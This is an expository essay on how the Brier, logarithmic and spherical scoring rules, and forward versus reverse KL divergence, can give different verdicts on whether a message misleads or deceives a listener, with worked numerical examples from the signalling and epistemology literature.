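# How the choice of proper scoring rule or divergence changes which messages count as misleading

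## Measuring whether a message misleads

A message misleads someone, in the ordinary sense, when it leaves their beliefs further from the truth than before. To measure this, people represent partial beliefs as probabilities and use scoring rules to calculate how far those beliefs are from the truth. A scoring rule is a function that takes a set of probabilities and the answer that turned out to be true, and returns a number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to weather forecasting, where Brier in 1950 looked for a penalty that forecasters could not reduce by reporting dishonestly. Scoring rules have since spread to economics, psychology, machine learning and the philosophy of belief. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgement Open grades its forecasters with Brier's rule and Metaculus uses a logarithmic one. Different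 rules often give the same answer about whether a change in belief brought someone closer to the truth. Sometimes they don't, and then whether the message that caused the change counts as misleading depends on which rule is used.

### Speaker, listener and credences

The simplest setting has a speaker, a listener and a set of possibilities, called options, exactly one of which is true. The speaker knows which one. The listener does not, and gives each option a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, with the credences summing to 1. The philosopher David Lewis introduced games of this kind in 1969, and later writers on signalling call the two players "sender" and "receiver". *Signals* (Skyrms 2008), a draft of the book Brian Skyrms published in 2010, uses them to study communication among animals and bacteria as well as people. Signals in these games have no built-in meaning. The information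 in a signal is the change it makes to the listener's probabilities, which depends on how often speakers send it in each circumstance.

In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis (not the David Lewis of signaling games) imagine a species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic. A male who meets a female cannot tell which type she is, so he starts with credences of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Terrestrial females send a certain signal seven times in nine, amphibious females send it twice in nine, and aquatic females never send it. His updated credences are found by multiplying each starting credence by the rate at which that type sends the signal, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Because the starting credences are equal, the updated ones are proportional to these rates, and he ends at (7/9, 2/9, 0). If the female is in fact amphibious,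 his credence in the truth has dropped from 1/3 to 2/9. The male doesn't need to be able to do this arithmetic, because evolution or learning can tune his responses as if he could.

### Skyrms's test and its flaw

In the 2010 book, Skyrms proposed that a signal in such cases is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true option or raises the probability of a false one. The amphibious female's signal does both.

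Skyrms's test counts a message as misleading if it lowers credence in the true option or raises credence in a false one. With two options these conditions coincide, since any credence the true option loses goes to the false one. With three or more, credence lost by one false option can go to another even while the true option gains. Fallis and Lewis show that the test can therefore count both a change in credence and its exact reversal as misleading. Suppose the first of three options is true, and a message moves the listener from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). The message is misleading on the test because it raises credence in the second option, which is false, although it also raises credence in the truth. A second message that moves the listener back to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is misleading too, because it raises credence in the third option, also false, from 1/5 to 1/3.

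Fallis and Lewis grant that this is very strange rather than contradictory, and they add a stranger case. Suppose a further message moves the listener from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). This message also counts as misleading, because the third option, which is false, has risen from 1/5 to 1/4. Yet together the two misleading messages move the listener from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which is plainly an improvement, since the truth has gained probability and both false options have lost it. Pieces of evidence do sometimes mislead singly and inform jointly, but usually because the later piece no longer misleads someone who already has the earlier one. Here the later message counts as misleading even for a listener who has received the earlier one.

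### Less accurate than before

The repair keeps Skyrms's underlying thought, that misleading information moves probabilities in the wrong direction, and changes how to tell which direction is wrong. On Fallis and Lewis's definition a message misleads if and only if it makes the listener's credences less accurate. This gives a quantity:

misleadingness = inaccuracy after the message − inaccuracy before it

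A positive value means that the message misled the listener, and a negative value means that it brought the listener closer to the truth. Under this definition, many messages that rule out a false option are not misleading, although Skyrms's test counts them as misleading whenever there are three or more options.

Fallis and Lewis's account of misleading messages needs a measure of inaccuracy, but they don't choose one. In a footnote, they say that some philosophers defend the logarithmic rule and others the Brier rule, and that Skyrms's measure of information, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, would have led him to the logarithmic rule. They stay neutral because, they write, "nothing here hangs on the outcome of this debate."

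For their examples that is correct, and they can show it without choosing a rule. The amphibious female's signal lowers the male's credence in the truth, but it also reduces his credence in the false aquatic option to zero, and it is not obvious that the loss outweighs the gain. They therefore introduce a halfway point, (2/3, 1/3, 0), with the true option listed second. It gives the truth the same credence as his starting point, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but puts the rest on a single falsehood, and no measure in the literature treats that as an improvement. His actual end point, (7/9, 2/9, 0), is worse than the halfway point on any sensible measure, because the truth has less credence and no false option has less, so the signal misled him whichever rule one prefers.

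The question from here on is when the choice of scoring rule or divergence does matter. In *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, Lewis and Fallis reject the Brier rule as a measure of accuracy over time because of how it scores the elimination of a false option. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) make the same objection in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, using cases from the history of science.

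### Three scoring rules

Write p for the listener's credence in the true option, and q₁, q₂ and so on for the credences in the false ones. The three rules that philosophers cite most often are then:

Brier: (1 − p)² + q₁² + q₂² + …

Logarithmic: −ln p

Spherical: 1 − p / √(p² + q₁² + q₂² + …)

Under all three rules, a score of 0 means perfect accuracy and higher scores are worse. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and its target, which is 1 for the true option and 0 for the others, so the worst possible score is 2. The logarithmic score depends only on p, the listener's credence in the true option, and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The spherical score divides p by the length of the credence vector and subtracts the result from 1, so it stays between 0 and 1.

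Take the shift that caused the trouble for Skyrms's test. At (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), with the first option true, the Brier score is 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.56. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Credences (first option true) | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.667 | 1.099 | 0.423 |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | 0.560 | 0.916 | 0.333 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.375 | 0.693 | 0.184 |

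The values in every column fall from top to bottom. The move from the first row to the second has a misleadingness of about −0.11 under the Brier rule, −0.18 under the logarithmic rule and −0.09 under the spherical rule, so it isn't misleading under any of them. The reverse move has the same values with positive signs, so it is misleading under all three. This removes the oddity, because at most one of two opposite moves can now be misleading.

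Only the signs are comparable across the columns. Waghmare and Ziegel treat two rules as equivalent when one equals the other times a positive constant, plus a term that depends only on which option is true. The extra term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and the constant changes the size of the difference but not its sign. This equivalence also allows a simpler Brier score for yes/no questions. The full sum counts the same squared gap twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", so the simpler score counts it once, as (x − y)², where x is the credence in "yes" and y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

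### Strict propriety

All three rules are strictly proper, which means that a person's own credences have a better expected score, by that person's lights, than any other credences would. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain, and wonders how a credence of x would fare. On the Brier rule for yes/no questions, the score is (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it does not. Weighted by the person's own credences, the expected score is

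0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x² = 0.21 + (x − 0.7)²

The squared term is zero only at x = 0.7. The expected score is 0.21 for staying at 0.7, 0.25 for moving to 0.9, and 0.30 for moving to 1.

A rule that looks just as natural scores a credence by its plain distance from the truth, without squaring. For a person who is 70% confident of rain, the expected score of a credence x in rain is 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x, or 0.7 − 0.4x, which keeps falling all the way to x = 1. Lower scores are better, so this person would expect to do better by becoming certain of rain without learning anything. Lewis and Fallis say that a rule of this kind makes beliefs "pathologically unstable". A measure of misleadingness based on it would also count overclaiming as help. If the evidence supports 0.7, a speaker who talks the listener up from 0.7 to certainty improves the listener's expected score from 0.42 to 0.30.

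Lewis and Fallis report an objection to strict propriety from Blackwell and Drucker (2019). The objection is that someone who realises she updated badly in the past ought to be free to correct her credences without new evidence, and strict propriety seems to forbid this. This objection is about how people should manage their own beliefs, so it has less force against a rule that an onlooker uses to score a message.

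A more serious limitation of strict propriety here is that infinitely many scoring rules satisfy it. They all rank the best-supported credences first, but they can rank other credences differently. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that these rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Listeners are nearly always imperfect in this sense, both before and after a message.

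A reader's comment under the forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives an example in which the verdict depends on the scoring rule. The post had measured accuracy by the logarithm of the credence in the true option, and the commenter objected that people act on all of their credences, not just that one. Suppose a seeker wants an object that lies north, south, east or west, and starts with a credence of 1/4 in each. Two thirds of witnesses point the right way, and the rest point the opposite way. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker, who knows the proportions, moves to 2/3 on south and 1/3 on north, and walks directly away from the object. The message did not mislead the seeker by the logarithmic score, which improves from 1.39 to 1.10 because credence in the truth rose from 1/4 to 1/3. It did mislead the seeker by the Brier score, which worsens from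 0.75 to 0.89, and by the spherical score, which worsens from 0.50 to 0.55.

### Misleading, lying and deceiving

Whether a message misleads in this sense depends only on the listener, not on what the speaker believed, wanted or gained. This distinguishes misleading from lying and deceiving.

To lie is to say what one believes to be false. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) also requires that the speaker intend the hearer to believe the statement, but not that the hearer does believe it. A lie that doesn't change the listener's credences is therefore still a lie, but its misleadingness is zero. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing him to be somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there. If the guards believed the prisoner at all,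 his lie even moved their credences towards the truth. The opposite case is the palter, a true statement chosen for the false impression it gives. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend that week, and she replies that he has had mononucleosis for a fortnight. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

To deceive, a signal must mislead the listener and also meet some condition on the speaker. Traditionally that condition is intent, and many philosophers use "mislead" for a broader category that includes accidents. Intent is of little use for fireflies, so Skyrms and many biologists instead call a misleading signal deceptive if the speaker gains from sending it. The gain explains why such signals keep recurring. Fallis and Lewis accept this outline but think Skyrms is wrong to measure the gain against what the speaker would have received had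 the listener known the truth. In one of their games, a misleading signal gets the speaker 4, compared with 0 if the listener knew the truth, but a signal that conveyed nothing would have gotten the speaker 12, so sending the misleading one looks like a mistake. On either way of measuring the gain, a signal has to mislead in order to deceive, so a scoring rule that changes which signals count as misleading can also change which count as deceptive.

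Economists have also defined deception without a scoring rule. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, compares the listener's beliefs after a message with the beliefs that another available message would have produced, rather than with the listener's starting beliefs. A message is deceptive if the beliefs it induces are a mixture of those alternative beliefs and beliefs that give the truth zero probability. Suppose the first of three options is true, and a speaker who could have revealed this outright moves the listener only from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). The new beliefs are a mixture with weight 2/5 on certainty of the truth and 3/5 on (0, 2/3, 1/3), so the message is deceptive by Sobel's definition, although it made the listener more accurate under all three rules. Sobel's baseline suits anyone who wants to hold speakers to full disclosure, while a comparison with the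 listener's starting credences shows only whether the message did any harm.

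## Scoring rules as divergences, and which direction of KL divergence to use

The examples so far scored the listener against a known truth, but often nobody knows the truth yet. For example, today's evidence may support a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow, and a message may move a listener from 0.5 to 0.6. The obvious benchmark is then the informed credence, the probability that the available evidence supports, and a message misleads if it leaves the listener further from that benchmark than before. Applying this test requires a measure of distance between two sets of credences. Every strictly proper scoring rule supplies exactly one, called its divergence. The logarithmic rule supplies the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence usually changes when its two arguments are swapped, and only one of the two orders comes from a proper scoring rule.

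### From a scoring rule to a divergence

From here on, b stands for the whole list of informed credences, one for each option, and p for the listener's whole list. Write S(p, i) for the score of p when option i is true. By the lights of b, the expected score of p is

S(b, p) = b₁S(p, 1) + b₂S(p, 2) + …

Strict propriety means that this sum is smallest when p equals b. Even then it is usually above zero, because the evidence leaves the answer open. Dawid (2007), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, calls this unavoidable part the entropy, H(b) = S(b, b), and subtracts it to obtain the divergence:

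D(b, p) = S(b, p) − H(b)

The divergence is the avoidable part of the listener's expected inaccuracy. It is zero when p equals b and positive otherwise. *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization* (Harremoës, 2017) calls the same quantity regret, the loss from acting as if p were right when b is. In the earlier rain example, for someone 70% confident of rain, a credence of x had an expected Brier score of 0.21 + (x − 0.7)², where 0.21 is the entropy and the squared term is the divergence.

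The next step is to see what shape the divergence must have. Hold p fixed and let b vary. The expected score S(b, p) is then a sum of fixed numbers weighted by the entries of b, so its graph is straight: a line for a yes/no question, a flat plane for three options. Now define G(b) = −H(b). By strict propriety, the straight graph of −S(b, p) touches G at the point b = p and lies below it everywhere else. A function that has such a line or plane beneath it at every point is strictly convex, which means that it curves upwards like a bowl. Where G is smooth, the line or plane is its tangent at p, so

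−S(b, p) = G(p) + ∇G(p)·(b − p)

Here ∇G(p) is the list of slopes of G at p, one for each option, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Putting this into the definition of the divergence, with G(b) in place of −H(b), gives

D(b, p) = G(b) − G(p) − ∇G(p)·(b − p)

A quantity of this form is called a Bregman divergence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes it geometrically as the vertical gap, measured at the informed credences, between the surface G and its tangent plane at the listener's credences.

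In the rain example, suppose the listener has a credence of 0.9 and the evidence supports 0.7. For a yes/no question under the Brier rule, G(x) = x² − x. At 0.9 the curve has height −0.09 and slope 0.8, so the tangent at that point has height −0.09 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.25 at 0.7. The curve has height −0.21 at 0.7. The gap between the curve and the tangent is 0.04, the square of the distance between 0.9 and 0.7.

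The derivation also works in reverse, so any strictly convex function G gives a strictly proper rule. We draw the tangent to G at p and define S(p, i) as minus the tangent's height at the point where option i is certain. The expected score of p under b is then minus the tangent's height at b. No tangent to G rises above G, and only the tangent drawn at b reaches G there, so p = b has the best expected score. There are therefore infinitely many strictly proper rules, one for every strictly convex function, apart from differences that never affect a comparison. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the result for a finite number of options to McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971, and the general version to Gneiting and Raftery in 2007.

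*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves the yes/no case in both directions. The proof includes functions with corners, where several lines touch G at one point and the rule must use one of them. If part of G is straight, a single tangent touches it at many points. The rule is then proper but not strictly proper, since a person might expect someone else's credences to score as well as her own.

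### The three rules as divergences

For the three rules in common use, the functions are:

| Rule | G(b) | D(b, p) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | sum of bᵢ², minus 1 | sum of (bᵢ − pᵢ)² |
| Logarithmic | sum of bᵢ ln bᵢ | sum of bᵢ ln(bᵢ / pᵢ) |
| Spherical | length of b, minus 1 | length of b, minus b·p / (length of p) |

The Brier divergence is squared distance. The logarithmic divergence is KL divergence with the informed credence as its first argument, or forward KL. The spherical divergence is the length of b multiplied by one minus the cosine of the angle between b and p, so the listener's credences matter only through their direction. Length is strictly convex over credences even though it is linear along any ray from the origin, because no two different lists of credences that each sum to 1 lie on the same ray.

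Measuring misleadingness by the lights of b means taking the expected score after the message and subtracting the expected score before it. Each expected score is a divergence plus the same entropy H(b), so the entropy cancels:

expected misleadingness = D(b, after) − D(b, before)

When the truth is known, b assigns probability 1 to the true option and 0 to the rest. Its entropy is then zero under all three rules, so D(b, p) is the score of p. The measure from the previous section is therefore a special case of this one.

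Suppose a car won't start, and a mechanic's evidence supports a credence of 0.6 that the battery is at fault, 0.3 that it's the alternator and 0.1 that it's the starter motor. The driver begins with a credence of 1/3 in each, and a message moves her to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1).

| Rule | Entropy of b | D before | D after | Expected misleadingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.540 | 0.127 | 0.020 | −0.107 |
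| Logarithmic | 0.898 | 0.201 | 0.023 | −0.178 |
| Spherical | 0.322 | 0.101 | 0.015 | −0.086 |

The message helped under all three rules. But if the fault turns out to be in the starter motor, the message misled her relative to the truth. Her credence in the starter motor fell from 1/3 to 0.1, so her logarithmic score rose from 1.10 to 2.30. These verdicts don't conflict, because the first uses the informed credence as its benchmark and the second uses the truth. Someone who honestly passes on good evidence will sometimes lead a listener away from the truth through bad luck, so a critic judging the speaker's conduct will usually care more about the informed credence.

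### Forward and reverse KL

For the Brier rule, nobody has to decide which set of credences goes first, because squared distance is the same in both directions. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, only one special class of rules, the kernel scores, has symmetric divergences. The logarithmic and spherical rules are outside it. Exchanging b and p in the spherical divergence replaces the length of b with the length of p and leaves the angle alone. With KL divergence the exchange changes more:

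forward KL = sum of bᵢ ln(bᵢ / pᵢ)

reverse KL = sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ / bᵢ)

By convention, an option whose weight in front of the logarithm is zero contributes nothing.

Both directions compare the two credences in each option by taking the logarithm of their ratio. Forward KL weights these logarithms by the informed credence, and reverse KL weights them by the listener's. When the truth is known, forward KL reduces to the logarithmic score, ln(1/p), where p is the listener's credence in the true option. In reverse KL, every false option in which the listener has any credence contributes the logarithm of a positive number divided by zero, so the total is infinite unless the listener is already certain of the truth. For example, if the first option is true and a message moves the listener from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), reverse KL is infinite before and after, so the change is undefined.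 Reverse KL therefore cannot replace a scoring rule when the truth is known, because it cannot measure the improvement from even such a helpful message.

When the benchmark assigns probability to several options, both directions of KL divergence can be finite and still give different answers about whether a message is misleading. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.30 in rain, and a message moves the listener from 0.06 to 0.60.

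| Listener's credence in rain | Forward KL from 0.30 | Reverse KL from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (before) | 0.276 | 0.181 |
| 0.60 (after) | 0.184 | 0.192 |

The message is helpful by forward KL, with an expected misleadingness of −0.093, but slightly misleading by reverse KL, at +0.011, because the two directions weight errors differently. Before the message, the listener's credence in rain was 0.06, a fifth of the informed credence of 0.30. Forward KL weights that error by the informed credence and reverse KL by the listener's own, so the starting point scores better under reverse KL. The message also moves the listener's credence from below the informed credence to above it, and such overshooting can make proper scoring rules disagree too.

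The two directions of KL divergence give nearly the same value when the listener's credence is close to the benchmark. If the informed credence is 0.30 and the listener's is 0.28, forward KL is 0.00098 and reverse KL is 0.00097. The choice of direction therefore matters most when the listener's credence is far from the benchmark, either before or after the message.

Papers order the arguments of a divergence differently, which makes it easy to pick the wrong direction. Dawid puts the true distribution first and the forecast second. Waghmare and Ziegel put the forecast first in their general notation for a divergence, then correctly expand the logarithmic case into a KL divergence with the true distribution first. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, also put the forecast first, but their printed formula for KL weights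 the logarithms by the forecast, which makes it reverse KL. Their own definition of a score's divergence leads to forward KL, and only forward KL has the properties they attribute to the formula. Readers can tell which direction a formula uses from the quantity outside the logarithm, which in forward KL is the informed credence.

### What each direction treats as a serious error

Suppose a doctor's tests leave two diagnoses equally likely and rule out a third, so the informed credence is (0.5, 0.5, 0). One message makes the patient certain of the first diagnosis, so the patient's credence is (1, 0, 0). Another leads the patient to think the third diagnosis is as likely as not, with credence (0.25, 0.25, 0.5).

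Forward KL is infinite for the first patient, because he has entirely dismissed a diagnosis to which the evidence gives a credence of 0.5. It is ln 2, or about 0.693, for the second patient, who believes in a diagnosis that the evidence excludes. Reverse KL swaps these two values. The Brier and spherical divergences are finite in both cases.

The same contrast appears when no credence is zero. Let the evidence support (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), with two patients whose beliefs resemble the previous ones:

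| Patient's credences | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) | 0.60 | 1.27 |

A message that moved a patient from the first row to the second would be helpful by forward KL and misleading by reverse KL, in both cases by a wide margin.

One argument for reverse KL is that people who worry about false rumours tend to worry about beliefs that the evidence rules out, and forward KL is fairly lenient about those. It penalises credence in an excluded option only because that credence is missing from the live ones. But this is a complaint about the logarithmic rule, and switching to reverse KL to answer it has a serious drawback, since reverse KL doesn't work when the truth is known. The Brier and spherical divergences still work in that case, and both depend on how the listener spreads credence over false options.

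Reverse KL, the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ / bᵢ), is how much worse the listener, judging by his own credences p, would expect his logarithmic score to be if he adopted the expert's credences b. It is also an expected loss, but it uses the credences of the person who may have been misled to compute the expectation, and it scores the expert's. It is infinite for the second patient because he thinks there is an even chance that the excluded diagnosis is right, in which case the doctor's credences would have an infinite score. Reverse KL is a reasonable measure of how bad the doctor's opinion looks to the patient, but it is the wrong measure for evaluating the patient's credences.

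### Estimating the change from outcomes

Forward KL also has the practical advantage that an onlooker can estimate the expected misleadingness of a series of messages without knowing the informed credence in any of the cases.

Take the listener who moved from 0.06 to 0.60, and suppose the same thing happens on a hundred days, thirty of which turn out rainy. On each rainy day, the message lowered the listener's logarithmic score by ln(0.60/0.06), or 2.303. On each dry day it raised the score by ln(0.94/0.40), or 0.854. The average change is

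0.3 × (−2.303) + 0.7 × 0.854 = −0.093

This matches the change in forward KL in the earlier table. The onlooker needed only the listener's credences and the weather, not what the evidence supported on any particular day. Real frequencies vary by chance, so a real record would give an estimate rather than an exact match. Forecasting competitions rely on the same fact. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how organisers compare two forecasters by their average scores on what actually happened. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues note that average score gives the same ranking as the corresponding divergence from the observed frequencies. Statisticians also fit models this way. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, point out that choosing the model with the smallest divergence from the data amounts to choosing the one with the smallest total score.

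This is possible because of a property Dawid identifies. For any two sets of credences p and p′, the difference D(b, p) − D(b, p′) is a straight-line function of b. Outcomes reveal the average of b over many cases, and the average of a straight-line function of b depends only on that average. Dawid adds that the divergences that come from scoring rules are essentially those that have this property, are never negative, and are zero when their arguments are equal. One can therefore test a proposed measure by holding the listener's credences before and after the message fixed, varying the benchmark, and checking whether the change in the measure plots as a straight line.

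Reverse KL fails the test because the change in it depends on the logarithms of the informed credences, which are not linear in the credences themselves. For example, suppose the listener's credence in rain always moves from 0.06 to 0.60 in two places. In the first place, the informed credence is 0.30 every day. In the second, it is 0.10 on half the days and 0.50 on the other half, in random order. It rains on 30% of days in both, and nobody who saw only the weather and the listener's credences could tell the two places apart. The average change in forward KL is −0.093 in both, but the average change in reverse KL is 0.011 in the first and 0.147 in the second. No method that uses only the weather and the listener's credences can recover the right reverse KL value for both places.

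Forward KL's advantage applies only to differences between divergences. We can't estimate the divergence itself from outcomes alone, because it includes the entropy, which is also a nonlinear function of the true probabilities. A listener with an average logarithmic score of 0.69 on yes/no questions might hold exactly the right credences about fair coin tosses, or might be assigning 0.5 to every answer in a field where an expert could be nearly certain. This doesn't matter for a measure of misleadingness, which is a difference between two divergences, so the entropy cancels.

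### How far a belief moved

A third KL divergence comes up in the literature on signals, and it leaves the benchmark out altogether. It compares the listener's new credences with the old ones:

KL(new, old) = sum of newᵢ ln(newᵢ / oldᵢ)

This is how Skyrms measures the quantity of information in a signal. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, sets out the pieces. The information that a signal carries in favour of a state of the world is the logarithm of the state's probability given the signal, minus the logarithm of its probability beforehand. Skyrms proposes that the list of these values, one per state, is the signal's informational content. Averaging the list, with the new probabilities as weights, gives the KL divergence from old to new. (Skyrms uses logarithms to base 2 and so counts in bits. The figures here use natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693.)

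The quantity of information measures how far a signal moves the listener's beliefs, whether or not they move towards the truth. In Fallis and Lewis's example, the signal always moves the male's beliefs from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0), so the quantity is always 0.569. The signal is helpful if the sender is terrestrial, because the first option is then true and his logarithmic score, which measures inaccuracy, falls by 0.847. It is misleading if she is amphibious, because the second option is then true and his score rises by 0.405.

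The list gives a separate value for each state, which the average leaves out. In this example the values are 0.847 for terrestrial, −0.405 for amphibious and minus infinity for aquatic. Under the logarithmic rule, the misleadingness of the signal is exactly the value for the true state with its sign reversed. This helps explain why Fallis and Lewis thought that Skyrms's choice of measure pointed towards that rule. Getting from his measure to the rule, however, requires changing the inputs to KL divergence, so that the truth comes first and the listener's credences second, and then comparing the results before and after the signal.

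The draft of Skyrms's book describes a simple game with two states, two signals and two acts. In this game, a signal can carry as much information as possible about both what the sender saw and what the receiver will do, even though the receiver does the wrong act every time. Skyrms comments that it then seems natural to say that information has not got across, or perhaps that misinformation has.

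Movement and progress coincide when the listener's new credences equal the informed credences. D(b, after) is then zero, and the expected misleadingness is −D(b, before), which under the logarithmic rule is −KL(new, old). The signalling example meets this condition on average, because the male updates correctly on the rates at which each type sends the signal. Of the females who send it, 7/9 are terrestrial and 2/9 are amphibious, so his average gain is 7/9 × 0.847 − 2/9 × 0.405 = 0.569. Skyrms's quantity is therefore the expected improvement in the logarithmic score for a listener who responds to the signal as the evidence warrants. Misleading messages are a problem largely because listeners don't always respond that way, and because even a correct response worsens the score in some individual cases.

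Misleadingness also differs from movement in that it adds up over a sequence of messages. The total is the listener's final inaccuracy minus her initial inaccuracy. If one message takes her from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) and another takes her back, the total misleadingness is zero, but the two movements are 0.044 and 0.049.

*Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2024) uses the same kind of quantity for a new purpose, to measure how much a message matters to a decision. It defines the pragmatic information in a message as the KL divergence between the prior and posterior probabilities of a variable that informs the decision, and shows that this equals an expected difference in the length of the shortest binary code for the variable. A measure of how far probabilities move suits this purpose, but a persuasive falsehood can matter as much as a truth. If someone starts at 0.5,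 a message that moves her to 0.99 has the same pragmatic information as one that moves her to 0.01, whichever answer is correct.

### Expected surprise

One definition of deception uses the speaker's own credences as the benchmark. In its first version, a speaker deceives a listener if she expects her statement to increase the forward KL divergence from her credences to his. In the second, simpler version, she deceives him if she expects the statement to make him more surprised to learn the truth, where surprise is minus the logarithm of his credence in the true option. This surprise is the logarithmic score, so in the second version she deceives him if she expects the statement to be misleading under the logarithmic rule.

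The two versions are equivalent if the speaker regards the listener's response as independent of the truth, because the entropy of her credences then cancels as before. The cancellation fails if she expects him to know better than she does. Suppose a patient thinks that two heart conditions are equally likely, and so does her cardiologist until she describes her symptoms. She expects her description to raise his credence in the right condition to 0.9, whichever condition that is. The expected divergence between her credences and his rises from 0 to 0.511, because she stays at 0.5 while he moves away, so by the first version she has deceived him. But his expected surprise falls from 0.693 to 0.105, so by the second version she has helped him. The second answer is plainly better, because a speaker's credences are a fair benchmark only when the listener has no better access to the truth.

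Neither version mentions intent, so the definition can apply to anything that predicts the effects of its messages. It still separates deception from honest error, because someone who passes on a falsehood she believes expects it to make the listener less surprised by the truth, even though it will make the listener more surprised.

The definition uses the logarithmic rule, but the reasoning behind it doesn't require that rule. One could equally say that a speaker deceives if she expects the listener's Brier score to rise. This can change the verdict, as it does for the seeker in the previous section, whose logarithmic score improved while his Brier score worsened. If the hostile witness knew where the object was and foresaw the seeker's response, the witness deceived him by the Brier version but not by the criterion of expected surprise.

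### Distances that match no proper rule

Statisticians have many other ways to measure how far apart two probability distributions are. One large family, the f-divergences, compares the distributions option by option through the ratio of their probabilities. For two distributions P and Q, an f-divergence is the sum of qᵢ f(pᵢ / qᵢ), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The family includes both directions of KL and three distances that are common in practice:

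- Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.
- Hellinger distance compares their square roots. Strictly, the square of the distance belongs to the family.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences from each distribution to the midpoint between them.

These distances have the advantage of being symmetric, so nobody has to choose a direction. They also never become infinite, and merging several options into one can't increase them.

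Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) prove in *Information Measures* that, for two or more options, forward KL is the only f-divergence that is also a Bregman divergence, up to a constant multiple. Every proper scoring rule's divergence is a Bregman divergence, so none of the three distances can come from a proper rule. The theorem also excludes reverse KL when the benchmark is in its usual place.

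The problem with such a measure is easiest to see when it is used to score beliefs against actual outcomes. On a yes/no question, the total variation between a credence and the truth is the plain distance between them. As the previous section showed, scoring by plain distance rewards a person who is 70% confident for becoming certain. Jensen–Shannon divergence rewards a milder exaggeration. If the evidence supports 0.7, the credence with the best expected score is about 0.82.

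Thorarinsdottir and colleagues give an example using Hellinger distance, which another climate scientist had proposed for comparing climate model output with observations. For an event with probability 0.25, they compare a forecast of 0.25 with a forecast of 0.10. After a single observation, the expected Hellinger distance from the outcome is 0.451 for the correct forecast and 0.377 for the incorrect one. In their simulations, the incorrect forecast also did better on average with samples of 2, 5, 6 and 10 observations. With squared Hellinger distance as the score for a single outcome, a forecast of exactly 0.10 has the best expected score when the true probability is 0.25.

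If we know the informed credence, we can measure the listener's distance from it directly instead of scoring her credences against outcomes, but for some distances the two methods disagree about whether a message misled. This can happen even though all of these distances are zero when the listener's credences match the benchmark and positive when they differ. Suppose the evidence supports 0.7 and a message moves the listener from 0.7 to 1. Her total variation from the benchmark rises from 0 to 0.3, so by that measure the message misled. Her total variation from the truth, averaged over many cases, falls, as plain distance did in the previous section, so by that measure the same message helped. With the divergence of a proper scoring rule, the two methods always agree, because they differ only by the entropy of the benchmark, which the message doesn't change.

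The conflict shrinks when each comparison draws on many observations of the same kind. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call Hellinger distance asymptotically proper because, as the sample grows, the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities and the best-scoring forecast approaches the honest one. That may be good enough for thirty years of temperature records. But a message about whether the battery is flat, or where an object lies, usually concerns a single event, so an onlooker can compare the listener's belief only with that one outcome.

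## Where the Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules agree and disagree

The Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules never give opposite verdicts on a message about a yes/no question whose answer is known. They can disagree when there are three or more options, or when the benchmark for a yes/no question is an informed credence rather than the truth.

### Yes/no questions

On a yes/no question, a listener with credence p in the right answer has credence 1 − p in the wrong one, so her score depends only on p. All three scores fall as p rises. Under each rule, then, a message misleads her exactly when it lowers p.

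The rules don't agree on how much a message misled her. Here is the misleadingness of four messages, each of which lowers p:

| Credence in the right answer | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.41 | 0.162 |
| 0.45 to 0.35 | 0.120 | 0.25 | 0.159 |
| 0.15 to 0.05 | 0.180 | 1.10 | 0.121 |
| 0.05 to 0.01 | 0.078 | 1.61 | 0.042 |

The worst of the four falls is different under each rule: from 0.15 to 0.05 under the Brier rule, from 0.05 to 0.01 under the logarithmic rule, and from 0.90 to 0.60 under the spherical rule.

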